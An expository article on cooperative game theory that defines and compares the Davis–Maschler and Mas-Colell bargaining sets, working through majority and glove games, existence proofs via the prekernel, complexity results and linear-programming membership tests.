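# The Davis–Maschler and Mas-Colell bargaining sets: how the definition of an objection changes the solution

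## Cooperative games, the core and the idea of answering an objection

Cooperative game theory studies how people who can make binding agreements divide the gains. Three firms might save money by sharing a warehouse, or several parties might form a government and hand out its ministries. Theorists start from what every possible group could earn and ask which divisions are stable or fair. A bargaining set is one way to define stability. It contains the divisions for which every objection has an answer. If some players threaten to leave because they could do better on their own, other players can make an offer that undermines the threat. Several bargaining sets exist because game theorists have disagreed about what should count as an objection or an answer. Of the two best known, Morton Davis and Michael Maschler introduced one in the early 1960s, and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the other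 in 1989.

### Games with transferable payoffs

A transferable utility (TU) game consists of a finite set N of players and a number v(S) for every coalition S. A coalition is any group of players, from a single player up to the grand coalition N, which contains everybody. The worth of S, v(S), is the amount its members can earn together and divide among themselves however they like. The empty coalition is worth 0. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, use a small example that is enough to illustrate the definitions. Each player alone earns 0, and the larger coalitions are worth v(12) = 4, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 6, where v(12) is short for v({1, 2}).

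A payoff vector x lists an amount for each player, for instance x = (3, 2, 1), and x(S) stands for the total that it gives to the members of S, so here x(12) = 5. The other basic terms, which Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, define in the same way, are these:

| Term | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preimputation | x(N) = v(N): the payoffs add up to exactly the worth of the grand coalition | (7, −2, 1) adds up to 6 |
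| Imputation | a preimputation with x(i) ≥ v(i) for every player i | (3, 2, 1) is one; (7, −2, 1) is not, since player 2 would do better alone |
| Excess of S at x | e(S) = v(S) − x(S) | at (1, 1, 4), e(12) = 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Superadditive game | v(S∪T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common | holds: for instance v(123) = 6 and v(12) + v(3) = 4 |
| Convex game | v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all S and T | fails: v(123) + v(1) = 6, but v(12) + v(13) = 7 |

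The excess is what a coalition could gain by rejecting x. (Iñarra and colleagues write it with the opposite sign, so in their notation a large excess means that a coalition is satisfied with x.) A game is convex if a player always adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. The example fails this condition because player 2 adds 4 to player 1 alone but only 3 to the pair of players 1 and 3. The game would be convex if v(123) were 7.

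In a nontransferable utility (NTU) game, each coalition has a set of attainable payoff vectors instead of a single sum to divide. A committee voting on a law is a typical case, because the law it chooses determines how well off each member is, and no member can transfer part of that to a colleague.

### The core, in two small games

The core is the set of preimputations x at which no coalition has a positive excess, so x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. This includes one-player coalitions, so everything in the core is an imputation. If a coalition S has a positive excess, its members can leave, earn v(S), pay each other what x would have paid them, and split the remaining e(S) equally, so they all gain. At (1, 1, 4) in the example above, players 1 and 2 could leave and take 2 each. At (3, 2, 1), every pair has an excess of −1 and no single player can gain by leaving, so it is in the core.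 Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition and describes the core as the outcomes from which there is "no tendency to move away".

Two three-player games will recur from here on. In the majority game, a coalition of two or three players is worth 1 and a single player is worth 0. This can represent three people deciding by majority vote how to divide a sum of money. In the glove game, player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 own a right glove each, and a pair of gloves is worth 1. So v(12) = v(13) = v(123) = 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Both games are superadditive, but neither is convex, because v(12) + v(13) = 2 exceeds v(123) + v(1) = 1 in both.

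The majority game has an empty core. At any preimputation x, the excess of players 1 and 2 is 1 − x(12), which equals player 3's payoff because the three payoffs add up to 1. Likewise, the excess of each other pair equals the payoff of the player left out. At least one player must receive 1/3 or more, so the other two can leave and share that amount on top of their current payoffs.

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found a general test for whether a game's core is empty. Aumann explains it in *Lectures on Game Theory* by giving each player one unit of time to divide among coalitions. A coalition that works for a fraction of the time earns that fraction of its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when the players cannot earn more than v(N) in total by dividing their time this way, and such a game is called balanced. In the majority game, each of the three pairs can work half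 the time, so together they earn 3/2. The grand coalition earns only 1, so the core is empty. Every convex game is balanced.

The core of the glove game is the single point (1, 0, 0). Players 1 and 2 must receive at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for player 3. Players 1 and 3 must also receive at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for player 2. The remaining point, (1, 0, 0), is in the core because no coalition has a positive excess there. Aumann, who presents the same game as a market with one buyer and two sellers, attributes the two zeros to cutthroat competition between the sellers. Even (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) lies outside the core, because players 1 and 2 could leave and gain 0.01 between them.

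### Objections that collapse

Under the core, a single objection is enough to rule out a proposal, even if other players could answer it. In the majority game, players 1 and 2 can object to the equal split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by forming a pair and taking 1/2 each. But player 3, who would be left with nothing, can offer 0.6 to player 2 and keep 0.4. Player 2 prefers 0.6 to 1/2, so the new pair breaks up and player 1 gets nothing instead of the original 1/3. Players 1 and 2 cannot prevent this by choosing a different division. If both are to get more than 1/3 out of a total of 1, both must get less than 2/3, so player 3 can offer either of them more than the objection does and still keep more than 1/3.

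Some threats cannot be answered this way. Aumann changes the glove game so that players 2 and 3 can earn 1/2 together, which makes the core empty, and supposes that players 1 and 2 have paired up and are considering (2/3, 1/3, 0). Player 1 threatens to join player 3 instead, keeping 5/6 and giving 1/6 to player 3. Player 2 can match that offer, because players 2 and 3 together earn 1/2, enough to give 1/6 to player 3 and leave player 2 with the original 1/3. But if player 1 offers 0.2 to player 3 and keeps 0.8, player 2 cannot match it without falling to 0.3. Player 1 therefore has a good claim to more than 2/3.

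The claim no longer holds at (3/4, 1/4, 0). To gain from there, player 1 would have to give player 3 less than 1/4, and player 2 can give 1/4 to player 3 and still keep 1/4. Likewise, player 2 can gain only by giving player 3 less than 1/4, and player 1 can match that and still keep 3/4. For this pairing, it is the only division at which each partner can answer every objection from the other.

The exchange follows a scheme that all bargaining sets share. A proposal is a payoff vector x for all the players. An objection to x is a coalition S together with a division y of its worth that the members of S prefer to x. A counterobjection is a coalition T together with a division z of its own worth, in which members of both S and T get at least what y gives them, and the other members of T get at least what x gives them. This is possible if v(T) is at least the sum of these minimum payoffs. In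 the majority game, player 2 must get at least the 1/2 from the objection and player 3 at least the 1/3 from the proposal, a total of 5/6, which is less than their coalition's worth of 1. An objection is justified if it has no counterobjection, and a bargaining set consists of the proposals to which there is no justified objection.

As Aumann explains, the core excludes any proposal that faces an objection, while the bargaining set excludes only those that face a justified one. A bargaining set therefore contains every proposal in the core and possibly others. In 1989, Bhaskar Dutta and colleagues extended the exchange beyond a single reply by allowing replies to replies. Iñarra and colleagues report that the resulting set is empty for at least one superadditive game with four players.

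In *Michael Maschler*, by Aumann, Gura and colleagues (2008), Robert Aumann recalls that the idea began in an argument after a lecture he gave at the Hebrew University in the late 1950s. He had spoken about the solution that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for cooperative games. Maschler, then working on complex functions, was not convinced, and Aumann challenged him to find something better. For months Maschler proposed definitions and Aumann found counterexamples, until Maschler proposed one that Aumann could not refute, though he thought it "overly complex and arbitrary". They published it in *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (Aumann and Maschler, 1964). By then Davis and Maschler, in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games* (1963), had published a three-page proof that the grand coalition always has a stable division under a variant of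 the definition, and a fuller paper followed in 1967. The classical bargaining set is named after Aumann, Davis and Maschler. Mas-Colell (1989), in *An equivalence theorem for a bargaining set*, adapted the idea to economies with very many traders and dropped the single player who leads the objection. In 1997 Ken-Ichi Shimomura studied a version in which everyone who joins an objection or a reply must gain strictly.

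### Four choices in a definition

The scheme does not specify who objects and against whom, which coalitions may reply, whether gains must be strict, or which proposals are considered.

An objection can come from one player and target another, or it can come from a coalition and target the proposal as a whole. In the glove game, this difference can determine whether a reply is allowed. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), players 1 and 2 can object by leaving with 0.65 and 0.35. Player 3's only useful reply is to offer 0.7 to player 1, who owns the only left glove, and keep 0.3, which is more than the original 1/4. This reply is valid if the objection belongs to the coalition of players 1 and 2. If it is player 1's objection against player 3, Davis and Maschler do not allow the reply, because it relies on the player who objected.

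Which coalitions may reply also depends on their overlap with the objecting one. Iñarra and colleagues describe a game with five players in which the grand coalition earns 5 and the proposal gives everyone 1. Players 1 and 2 can earn 2.1 together, and so can any two of the other three. When players 1 and 2 object with 1.05 each, players 3 and 4 can pair up and take 1.05 each. This reply satisfies the general scheme, but it draws nobody away from the objecting coalition. Shimomura (2021) remarks in *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation* that such a move is really directed at the original proposal. Lin Zhou therefore required in 1994 that the two coalitions overlap and that each also have members outside the other. In the five-player game, no coalition that meets this requirement earns enough to reply.

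In a TU game, requiring strict gains matters less for objections than for replies, because a coalition in which one member gains can share that gain among all its members. If a reply need only avoid losses, then, as Davis and Maschler note, a player who gets 0 from the proposal and could also earn 0 alone can counter any objection by forming a one-person coalition and staying at 0. Iñarra and colleagues doubt that a player who merely repeats the status quo could stop anyone from leaving. A definition that requires strict gains rules out this reply.

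The remaining choice is whether to allow all preimputations as proposals or only the imputations. Suppose two players can earn 1 each alone but only 1 together, and someone proposes that they cooperate and take 1/2 each. Player 1 objects by going off alone to earn 1, and player 2 replies by doing the same. If that counts as a reply, neither player has a justified objection to the proposal, even though it leaves both worse off than they would be alone. Allowing only imputations excludes this proposal.

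## Davis and Maschler: one player objects to another

In Davis and Maschler's bargaining set, every dispute is between two players. One claims part of the other's share and threatens to form a coalition that excludes the other. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The bargaining set*, put the claim roughly as "I deserve more than my suggested share". The other player responds by finding partners with whom they can keep their share even if the objector leaves.

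### The definition and a test for replies

Let x be an imputation, i the player who objects, and j the player whose share is in dispute.

- An objection of i against j is a coalition S that contains i but not j, together with a division y of v(S) that gives every member of S more than x does.
- A counterobjection of j is a coalition T that contains j but not i, together with a division z of v(T) that pays the members shared with S at least what y does and the others at least what x does.

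The Davis–Maschler bargaining set consists of the imputations at which no player has a justified objection against another.

In their 1963 paper, Davis and Maschler required a strict gain only for i, while the other members of S only had to avoid a loss. In a TU game this gives the same set, because i can share a small part of the gain with the rest of S. Sharing the gain only makes a reply harder, because j cannot recruit i and must offer more to recruit any other member of S.

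A coalition T can reply exactly when its worth covers the minimum payments to its members. If T\S stands for the members of T outside S, the condition is

v(T) ≥ y(T∩S) + x(T\S).

Subtracting x(T) from both sides turns the test into e(T) ≥ y(T∩S) − x(T∩S). The right-hand side is the total raise that the objection includes for the members of S whom j wants in T, and the excess of T must be at least that large. If S and T have no member in common, there is no raise to match, and j can reply through T whenever its excess is not negative.

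Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, work through a game in which v(12) = 20, v(13) = 30, v(23) = 40, v(123) = 42 and single players earn 0. At (8, 10, 24), player 3 can object to player 1 by joining player 2, since that pair has an excess of 40 − 34 = 6. If player 3 offers player 2 a raise of 2, to 12, player 1 can match it, because players 1 and 2 have an excess of 2. But if player 3 offers a raise of 4, to 14, and keeps 26, player 1 cannot match it. This objection is justified, so player 1 gets too much at (8, 10, 24). At the imputation (4, 14, 24), each pair has an excess of 2. An objector always keeps part of the gain, so the partner's raise is below 2 and the target can match it, which places (4, 14, 24) in the bargaining set.

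The objector i has an advantage because the reply cannot include i. In the earlier glove-game example at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), player 3's only useful reply to players 1 and 2 was to win over player 1. The objection against player 3 is therefore justified if player 1 leads it, but not if player 2 leads it with the same coalition and division. Iñarra and colleagues list this dependence on the leader among the unresolved problems of the definition.

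### The majority game and the glove game

In the majority game, suppose that player i gets less than player j, and let k be the third player. Player i objects to j by joining k. Their excess is x(j), because in this game the excess of a pair equals the payoff of the player left out. Player i gives k a raise strictly between x(i) and x(j) and keeps the rest of the gain. Player j cannot reply with k, because the excess of that pair is only x(i), which is too small to cover the raise. Player j cannot reply alone either, because a single player earns 0 and x(j) is positive. The objection is therefore justified.

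At (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), for example, player 1 can object to player 3 by offering 0.6 to player 2 and keeping 0.4. To counter, player 3 would have to give player 2 at least 0.6 and keep at least 0.5, but together they earn only 1.

So any imputation with unequal payoffs is outside the set. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), an objector again needs a partner. The pair can gain 1/3 in total, and the objector keeps some of it, so the partner gains less than 1/3. The target and the same partner can also gain 1/3 in total, so the target can always reply. The Davis–Maschler bargaining set of the majority game is therefore the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whereas the core is empty.

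In the glove game, if an imputation gives player 2 any positive amount, player 1 can object to player 2 by joining player 3, who owns the other right glove. Together they earn x(2) more than the imputation gives them, and they can split this surplus so that both gain. Player 2 has to reply without player 1, either alone or with player 3. Either way the coalition earns 0, which is less than player 2's current payoff, so the objection is justified. Player 1 has the same kind of objection against player 3 whenever x(3) is positive. Only (1, 0, 0) remains, and since it is in the core, nobody has an objection to it. The bargaining set of this game is therefore the same as its core, and both give the owners of right gloves 0.

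The two games differ in what a target can do without the objector. In the majority game, any player can replace any other, so the target can compete for the objector's partner on equal terms. In the glove game, no one can replace the owner of the left glove, so when that owner objects, the target can reply only with a coalition that is worth nothing.

### Why the prekernel lies in the set

Solving larger games directly is laborious because each objection can divide the gain in infinitely many ways. One way around this is to use the prekernel. For two players i and j, let s(i, j) be the largest excess of any coalition that contains i but not j, which is the most that i and some partners could gain by leaving the proposal without j. A preimputation belongs to the prekernel if s(i, j) = s(j, i) for every pair, so the two players in each pair can threaten each other equally.

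At any such point, j can answer every objection of i, and one coalition serves for all of them. Take the coalition T that contains j but not i and has the largest excess, so that e(T) = s(j, i). Suppose i objects through some coalition S. Then:

1. S contains i but not j, so e(S) ≤ s(i, j) = s(j, i) = e(T).
2. The members of S gain e(S) in total from the objection. Those who also belong to T gain less than e(S), because i takes part of the gain and is not in T. If no member of S is in T, their gain is 0, which is still less than e(S).
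3. So e(T) is larger than the total raise that T has to match, and T can reply.

Since i, j and S were arbitrary, no player has a justified objection, so every imputation in the prekernel belongs to the Davis–Maschler bargaining set. A similar argument works for Mas-Colell's version.

The bargaining set is often much larger than the prekernel. In the opening example of the previous section, where the pairs earn 4, 3 and 2 and the grand coalition earns 6, Iñarra and colleagues find that the prekernel contains only (3, 2, 1). But (4, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 2) are both in the core, so they are also in the bargaining set. In a two-player game where the players earn 1 together and nothing alone, neither can object to any split that gives both at least 0. The bargaining set therefore contains all such splits, while the prekernel contains only the equal one.

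Davis and Maschler (1965) introduced the kernel, a close relative of the prekernel, in *The kernel of a cooperative game*. The kernel is a subset of the bargaining set, and the paper includes an example in which the kernel's prediction seemed "frustrating". Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, found the arguments that players would prefer kernel outcomes to others in the bargaining set "not too convincing". They pointed out that balancing s(i, j) against s(j, i), which compares one player's possible gains with another's, reflects a balance of power only if payoffs are measured in comparable units. The prekernel does not need this interpretation when it is used to prove that the bargaining set is non-empty.

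### Existence

The prekernel is never empty, because it contains the prenucleolus, a version of the nucleolus that David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. Each preimputation gives a list of the excesses of all coalitions other than N, in descending order. The prenucleolus is the preimputation that makes the first number in this list as small as possible, then, among the ties, the second number, and so on. Such a preimputation exists because a bound on the largest excess keeps every player's payoff from falling far below what that player can earn alone, and since the payoffs have a fixed sum, none of them can become very large either.

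If s(i, j) were larger than s(j, i) at this point, a small transfer from j to i would lower the excess of every coalition that contains i but not j, including the one that attains s(i, j). It would raise the excess of every coalition that contains j but not i, but those excesses start below s(i, j) and would stay below it if the transfer were small enough. All other excesses would stay the same. The list would then be smaller at the first place where it changed, which contradicts the choice of the point. So s(i, j) = s(j, i) for every pair.

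It remains to show that the point is individually rational, meaning that it gives each player i at least v(i). Iñarra and colleagues show that this holds throughout the prekernel of a superadditive game. Suppose that x(i) < v(i) for some player i. Adding i to a coalition then always increases its excess, because the coalition's worth rises by at least v(i) and its total payoff by only x(i). Among coalitions other than N, those with the largest excess therefore all contain i. Choose one of them and a player j outside it. Then s(i, j) equals this largest excess, while s(j, i) is smaller, so x is not in the prekernel. Every superadditive TU game therefore has a non-empty Davis–Maschler bargaining set.

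Restricting the set to imputations matters even in superadditive games. Add to the majority game a fourth player who contributes nothing to any coalition, and consider the proposal (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2). Player 4 pays the others 0.2 for no reason, yet has no justified objection. Suppose player 4 objects to player 3 by joining players 1 and 2. The three gain 0.4 in total, and player 4 must keep some of it, so either player 1 or player 2 gets a raise below 0.2. Player 3 can match that raise, because any two of the first three players have an excess of 0.2. If player 4 objects by leaving alone, player 3 replies by pairing up with player 1. The other players have no justified objections either. When one of them objects, the target can reply through the coalition of everyone except the objector, whose excess of 0.4 is the largest in the game. Only the requirement x(4) ≥ v(4) rules the proposal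 out.

In games that are not superadditive, the prekernel may contain points that are not imputations. The kernel contains only imputations, and it allows s(i, j) to exceed s(j, i) if x(j) = v(j). Player j can then answer any objection of i by staying alone, so the kernel also lies in the bargaining set. Maschler and Peleg proved algebraically that the kernel is non-empty, whereas all earlier proofs had relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The Davis–Maschler bargaining set is empty only in games without imputations, such as one in which two players earn 1 each alone but only 1 together.

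The original 1963 proof predates the kernel. Davis and Maschler called player i stronger than player j at x if i has a justified objection against j, and showed that this relation has no cycles. Suppose that 1 is stronger than 2, 2 is stronger than 3, and 3 is stronger than 1. Suppose also that, of the three objecting coalitions, the one that 1 uses against 2 has the largest excess. Player 3 has a justified objection against 1, through a coalition with no larger an excess. This largest-excess coalition must contain player 3, because otherwise player 1 could use it to counter that objection. Player 2 has a justified objection against 3, so by the same reasoning the coalition must also contain player 2. But player 1 uses it to object against player 2, so it cannot contain player 2. The same argument rules out cycles of any length.

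It follows that at every imputation there is at least one player against whom nobody has a justified objection. For each player i, the set of imputations at which nobody has a justified objection against i is closed, and together these sets cover all imputations. If single players earn 0, the set for i also contains every imputation that gives i nothing, since i can always reply by staying alone. A lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz then implies that the sets share an imputation, at which no player has a justified objection against any other.

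Being stronger is not transitive, though. In a five-player example by Davis and Maschler, players 1, 2 and 3 have formed a coalition and get 10 each, while players 4 and 5 get nothing. The other productive coalitions are {1, 4}, which earns 40, {3, 5}, which earns 20, and {2, 4, 5}, which earns 30. Player 1 is stronger than player 2, because player 1 can offer 25 to player 4, and player 2 cannot match that within {2, 4, 5} while keeping 10. Similarly, player 2 is stronger than player 3, because player 2 can offer 15 to player 5. Yet player 1 has no justified objection against player 3, because player 3 can respond to any offer to player 4 by joining player 5, who has no part in the objection.

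### Players who have already formed several coalitions

The players in that example have already split into several coalitions, and the original definition covers this case. A coalition structure is a division of the players into separate coalitions, each of which shares out its own worth. Two players can object to each other only if they belong to the same coalition, because they then divide a common sum. Both may recruit partners from any coalition in the structure. The modified glove game in the previous section also began with a coalition structure, since players 1 and 2 had already paired up.

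Davis and Maschler showed that any one coalition in a structure can redivide its worth, with the payoffs outside it fixed, so that no member has a justified objection against another. For the grand coalition, this result is the existence theorem above. The result does not settle the case of several coalitions, because redividing the worth of one alters the threats available in the others. Peleg (1963), in *Existence theorem for the bargaining set M₁⁽ⁱ⁾*, proved that every coalition structure has a payoff vector in the bargaining set.

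The outcomes in the two running games are easy to work out with the test for replies:

| Coalition structure | Majority game | Glove game |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| {1, 2}, {3} | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| {1}, {2, 3} | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

At (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the majority game, player 3 would have a justified objection if all three players were in one coalition. If players 1 and 2 have formed a coalition without player 3, player 3 cannot object and matters only as a possible partner for one of them.

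This bargaining set is non-empty for every coalition structure, even the one in the last row, where all players stay alone. No two players there share a coalition, so nobody can object, even though any two players in the majority game could earn 1 together. Shimomura concludes that this bargaining set cannot select stable coalition structures. The core is more selective in some games. As he recounts, Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze showed in 1974 that in a balanced game the core is non-empty for exactly those structures that maximise the players' total earnings. In the glove game, this rules out the last two rows. The majority game is not balanced, so the result does not apply there.

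### Checking whether a proposal belongs to the set

To show that a proposal x is outside the set, one has to find a justified objection among infinitely many possible divisions y. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, reduce the search to linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast software exists. For each ordered pair of players i and j, and each coalition S with i and without j, they look for the division y that makes the number δ as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

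- y(S) = v(S)
- y(k) ≥ x(k) + δ for every k in S
- y(T∩S) + x(T\S) ≥ v(T) + δ for every coalition T with j and without i

If the largest δ is positive, every member of S gains and no counterobjection is possible, so y is a justified objection. If the largest δ is zero or negative for every pair of players and every coalition, x is in the bargaining set.

In the majority game at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), when player 1 objects to player 3 through {1, 2}, the conditions that matter are y(1) ≥ 0.2 + δ and y(2) ≥ 0.5 + δ. The second comes from the reply by players 2 and 3. Since y(1) + y(2) = 1, the largest possible δ is 0.15, with y = (0.35, 0.65). At the equal split, the conditions become y(1) ≥ 1/3 + δ and y(2) ≥ 2/3 + δ, so δ cannot be positive.

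A game with n players requires n(n − 1)·2ⁿ⁻² such programs: 12 for three players, 23,040 for ten and about 100 million for twenty. Delbianco and Tohmé consider the test practical for up to about ten players. In their application, the players are the input features of a prediction model, and the proposal divides credit for the variation in the model's predictions. They tested the credits that SHAP, a widely used method, assigns in a model of mobile phone prices, and found that the customer ratings feature has a justified objection against the main camera feature.

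Iñarra and colleagues state a false result that would make the check much simpler. For each pair of players, it compares each one's payoff with the most that player could keep without the other, by recruiting any of the remaining players at their payoffs in x. According to the result, x passes if, in every pair, both players get at least this amount or both get at most this amount. At (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the majority game, players 1 and 3 could each recruit player 2 for 0.3 and keep 0.7, which is more than either of them gets. The other two pairs pass in the same way, yet player 1 has a justified objection against player 3. The proof fails because it has player 3 give player 2 the original 0.3, when player 3 must match the 0.6 that player 1's objection offers.

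In some classes of games, it is easier to check whether an imputation is in the bargaining set. Peleg and Sudhölter (2015), in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*, recall the theorem of Maschler, Peleg and Shapley that the bargaining set of a convex TU game equals its core, so for these games it is enough to look for a coalition with a positive excess.

In general, the difficulty does not come from the linear programs. Greco and colleagues studied how the time needed to check a proposal grows with the size of the game's description. If the description lists the worth of every coalition, it is exponentially long, and the question becomes trivial. They therefore looked at games with short descriptions, especially graph games. In a graph game, every pair of players has a positive or negative number, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers of all pairs inside it. For 20 players,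 190 numbers determine more than a million worths.

For graph games, checking membership in the core was already known to be co-NP-complete. Whenever x is outside the core, a coalition with a positive excess is a short proof of this, but finding one may take exponential time. Greco and colleagues proved that checking membership in the Davis–Maschler bargaining set is Π₂ᵖ-complete, as Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou had conjectured. The class Π₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "for every A there is a B such that a given condition holds", and a complete problem is as hard as any of them. Here A is an objection and B is a reply. Proving that x is outside the set therefore requires both an objection and a demonstration that none of the exponentially many coalitions can answer it.

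Checking the kernel is of intermediate difficulty. With a subroutine that solved NP problems instantly, a computer could check membership in the kernel quickly by using binary search to find each s(i, j). Even such a subroutine would not be enough to check membership in the bargaining set quickly, unless complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. This result concerns the worst case, and it holds for every type of description that is at least as expressive as graph games and lets a computer calculate a coalition's worth quickly.

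Finding one member of the bargaining set can be far easier than checking whether a given division belongs to it. In a graph game, one candidate is the division that splits each pair's number equally between its two players. Under this division, the excess of any coalition S is minus half the sum of the numbers of the pairs with one player in S and one outside. The coalition of all players outside S has the same excess. If S contains i but not j, that other coalition contains j but not i, so s(i, j) = s(j, i) for every pair and the division lies in the prekernel. If it also gives every player at least 0, which is what each earns alone, it belongs to the bargaining set. Computing it takes only a few additions per player.

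## Mas-Colell: a coalition objects to the proposal

In the Davis–Maschler set, one player leads each objection and another player must answer it. Mas-Colell wanted a definition that would also work in markets with so many traders that each one has a negligible effect, so he removed both roles. In his version, a coalition objects to the proposal as a whole, and any coalition may reply.

### The definition

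Let x be a preimputation.

- An objection to x is a coalition S together with a division y of v(S) that gives no member of S less than x does and gives at least one member more.
- A counterobjection is a coalition T together with a division z of v(T). It gives the members shared with S at least what y does and the others at least what x does, and at least one member of T gets more than this minimum.

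The Mas-Colell bargaining set consists of the preimputations to which no coalition has a justified objection.

As Shimomura points out, objections and replies meet the same standard here: somebody gains and nobody loses. In a TU game, a coalition T can reply exactly when

v(T) > y(T∩S) + x(T\S).

If v(T) is larger than the sum of these minimum payments, T can make them and give the remainder to any of its members. Otherwise, T cannot make the payments and also give a member more. The corresponding Davis–Maschler condition has ≥ in place of >, so it allows replies in which no member gains. Under the strict inequality, a player who gets 0 cannot counter an objection by staying alone at 0, and S cannot counter its own objection by proposing the same division again. *On the non-emptiness of the Mas-Colell bargaining set* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 2005) also uses a variant in which a reply need only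 avoid losses. That variant has to exclude S explicitly, because otherwise S could counter every objection by repeating it.

The grand coalition can neither object nor reply, because the proposal already distributes all of v(N) and an objection only raises the payoffs that a reply must match.

*Core Equivalence Theorems for Infinite Convex Games* (Einy, Holzman and colleagues, 1997) lets a coalition distribute less than its worth when it objects. This does not change the set, because the same coalition could counter such an objection by distributing the rest. The paper's definition, like Mas-Colell's, does not require the game to be superadditive. Peleg and Sudhölter call the set defined above the prebargaining set and reserve the name "Mas-Colell bargaining set" for the imputations in it.

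The two definitions differ in all five of these respects:

| Choice | Davis–Maschler | Mas-Colell |
|---|---|---|
| Who objects, and against whom | player i against player j, through a coalition with i and without j | a coalition against the proposal |
| Which coalitions may reply | those with j and without i | all |
| Who must gain in an objection | every member (or only i, with the same result) | at least one member |
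| Who must gain in a reply | nobody | at least one member |
| Which proposals are considered | imputations | all preimputations |

Grabisch and Lorenzini describe the change as a move to objections "by one coalition against another". This is loose, because Mas-Colell's objections are not directed at an opponent. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) adopts Mas-Colell's form for games with uncertain outcomes because it is close to blocking, in which a coalition rejects a contract covering all the players and signs one of its own.

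Letting any coalition reply makes objections easier to answer, which enlarges the bargaining set, but requiring a gain from the reply makes them harder to answer, which shrinks it. Because an objection no longer depends on who leads it, a single calculation can settle whether a proposal belongs to the set.

### A test with one linear program

Suppose S objects to x with the division y. Let d(i) be the gain that the objection gives player i, which is y(i) − x(i) for the members of S and 0 for everybody else. No gain is negative, and together they add up to e(S). Subtracting x(T) from both sides of the condition for a reply turns it into

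e(T) > d(T).

A coalition T can therefore reply when its excess e(T) is larger than d(T), the total gain its members already get from the objection. The objection is justified if d(T) ≥ e(T) for every coalition T.

The gains add up to e(S), so d(T) is at most e(S) for any T. If the objection is justified, then e(T) ≤ d(T) ≤ e(S) for every T, so no coalition has a larger excess than S. Let E be the largest excess at x. Only a coalition with excess E can have a justified objection, and E must be positive.

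The converse also holds. Suppose that E is positive and that some non-negative numbers d(i) add up to E and satisfy d(T) ≥ e(T) for every T. Let S be a coalition whose excess is E. Then d(S) is at least E, so players outside S receive nothing. Adding d(i) to x(i) for each member of S gives a division of v(S) that no coalition can counter.

To test x, one can therefore solve a single linear program: make d(N) as small as possible, subject to d(i) ≥ 0 for every player and d(T) ≥ e(T) for every coalition. The minimum is never below E. There are three possible results:

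- If E = 0, x is in the core and therefore in the set.
- If E is positive and the minimum equals E, x is outside the set, and the solution d describes a justified objection.
- If the minimum is larger than E, x is in the set but not in the core.

With ten players, the program has ten unknowns and 1,023 conditions on coalitions. The Davis–Maschler test from the previous section would require 23,040 separate programs. The number of conditions still roughly doubles with each additional player, so the Mas-Colell test also becomes impractical for large games unless they have special structure.

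### The gains game

The numbers d can also be read as a core division of another game. In this game, which we can call the gains game at x, a coalition is worth the largest excess of any coalition inside it, or 0 if none of those excesses is positive. The grand coalition is then worth E. A division d of E is in the core of the gains game if every coalition receives at least what it, or any part of it, could gain by leaving x. These are the same conditions as in the linear program, so

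x is outside the Mas-Colell set exactly when x is outside the core and the gains game at x has a non-empty core.

Atay and Solymosi (2018), in *On bargaining sets of supplier-firm-buyer games*, attribute this theorem to Holzman (2001), in *The comparability of the classical and the Mas-Colell bargaining sets*. They call the gains game the maximal excess game, and others call it the monotonic cover of the excess game. Solymosi (1999), in *On the bargaining set, kernel and core of superadditive games*, had already used this game for the Davis–Maschler set. In a superadditive game, if the gains game at an imputation outside the core has a non-empty core, some player has a justified objection at that imputation. For the Davis–Maschler set, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the majority game below illustrates.

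In their 2015 paper on convex games, Peleg and Sudhölter extend half of the theorem to NTU games. They assume that if a coalition can make one member better off without harming the others, it can make all its members better off. If x is outside the core but the corresponding excess game has a nonempty core, adding a division from that core to x gives a justified objection.

Applying Bondareva and Shapley's test for an empty core to the gains game is a quick way to show that a proposal belongs to the Mas-Colell set. Each player again has one unit of time to divide among coalitions and may leave some of it unused, but now a coalition that works for a fraction of the time earns that fraction of its excess. A proposal outside the core belongs to the set exactly when the players can earn more than E in total. At the equal split in the majority game, each pair has an excess of 1/3. If each pair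 works half the time, the total is 1/2, which is more than E, so the equal split belongs to the set.

### The majority game

At an imputation x in the majority game, the excess of each pair equals the payoff of the player left out, and no single player has a positive excess. The gains in a justified objection would therefore have to satisfy

- d(1) + d(2) ≥ x(3)
- d(1) + d(3) ≥ x(2)
- d(2) + d(3) ≥ x(1)

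Adding these conditions and dividing by 2 shows that the three gains must add up to at least 1/2. They must also add up to E, which here is the largest of the three payoffs. If every player gets less than 1/2, then E is less than 1/2 and the gains cannot meet both requirements, so x belongs to the set.

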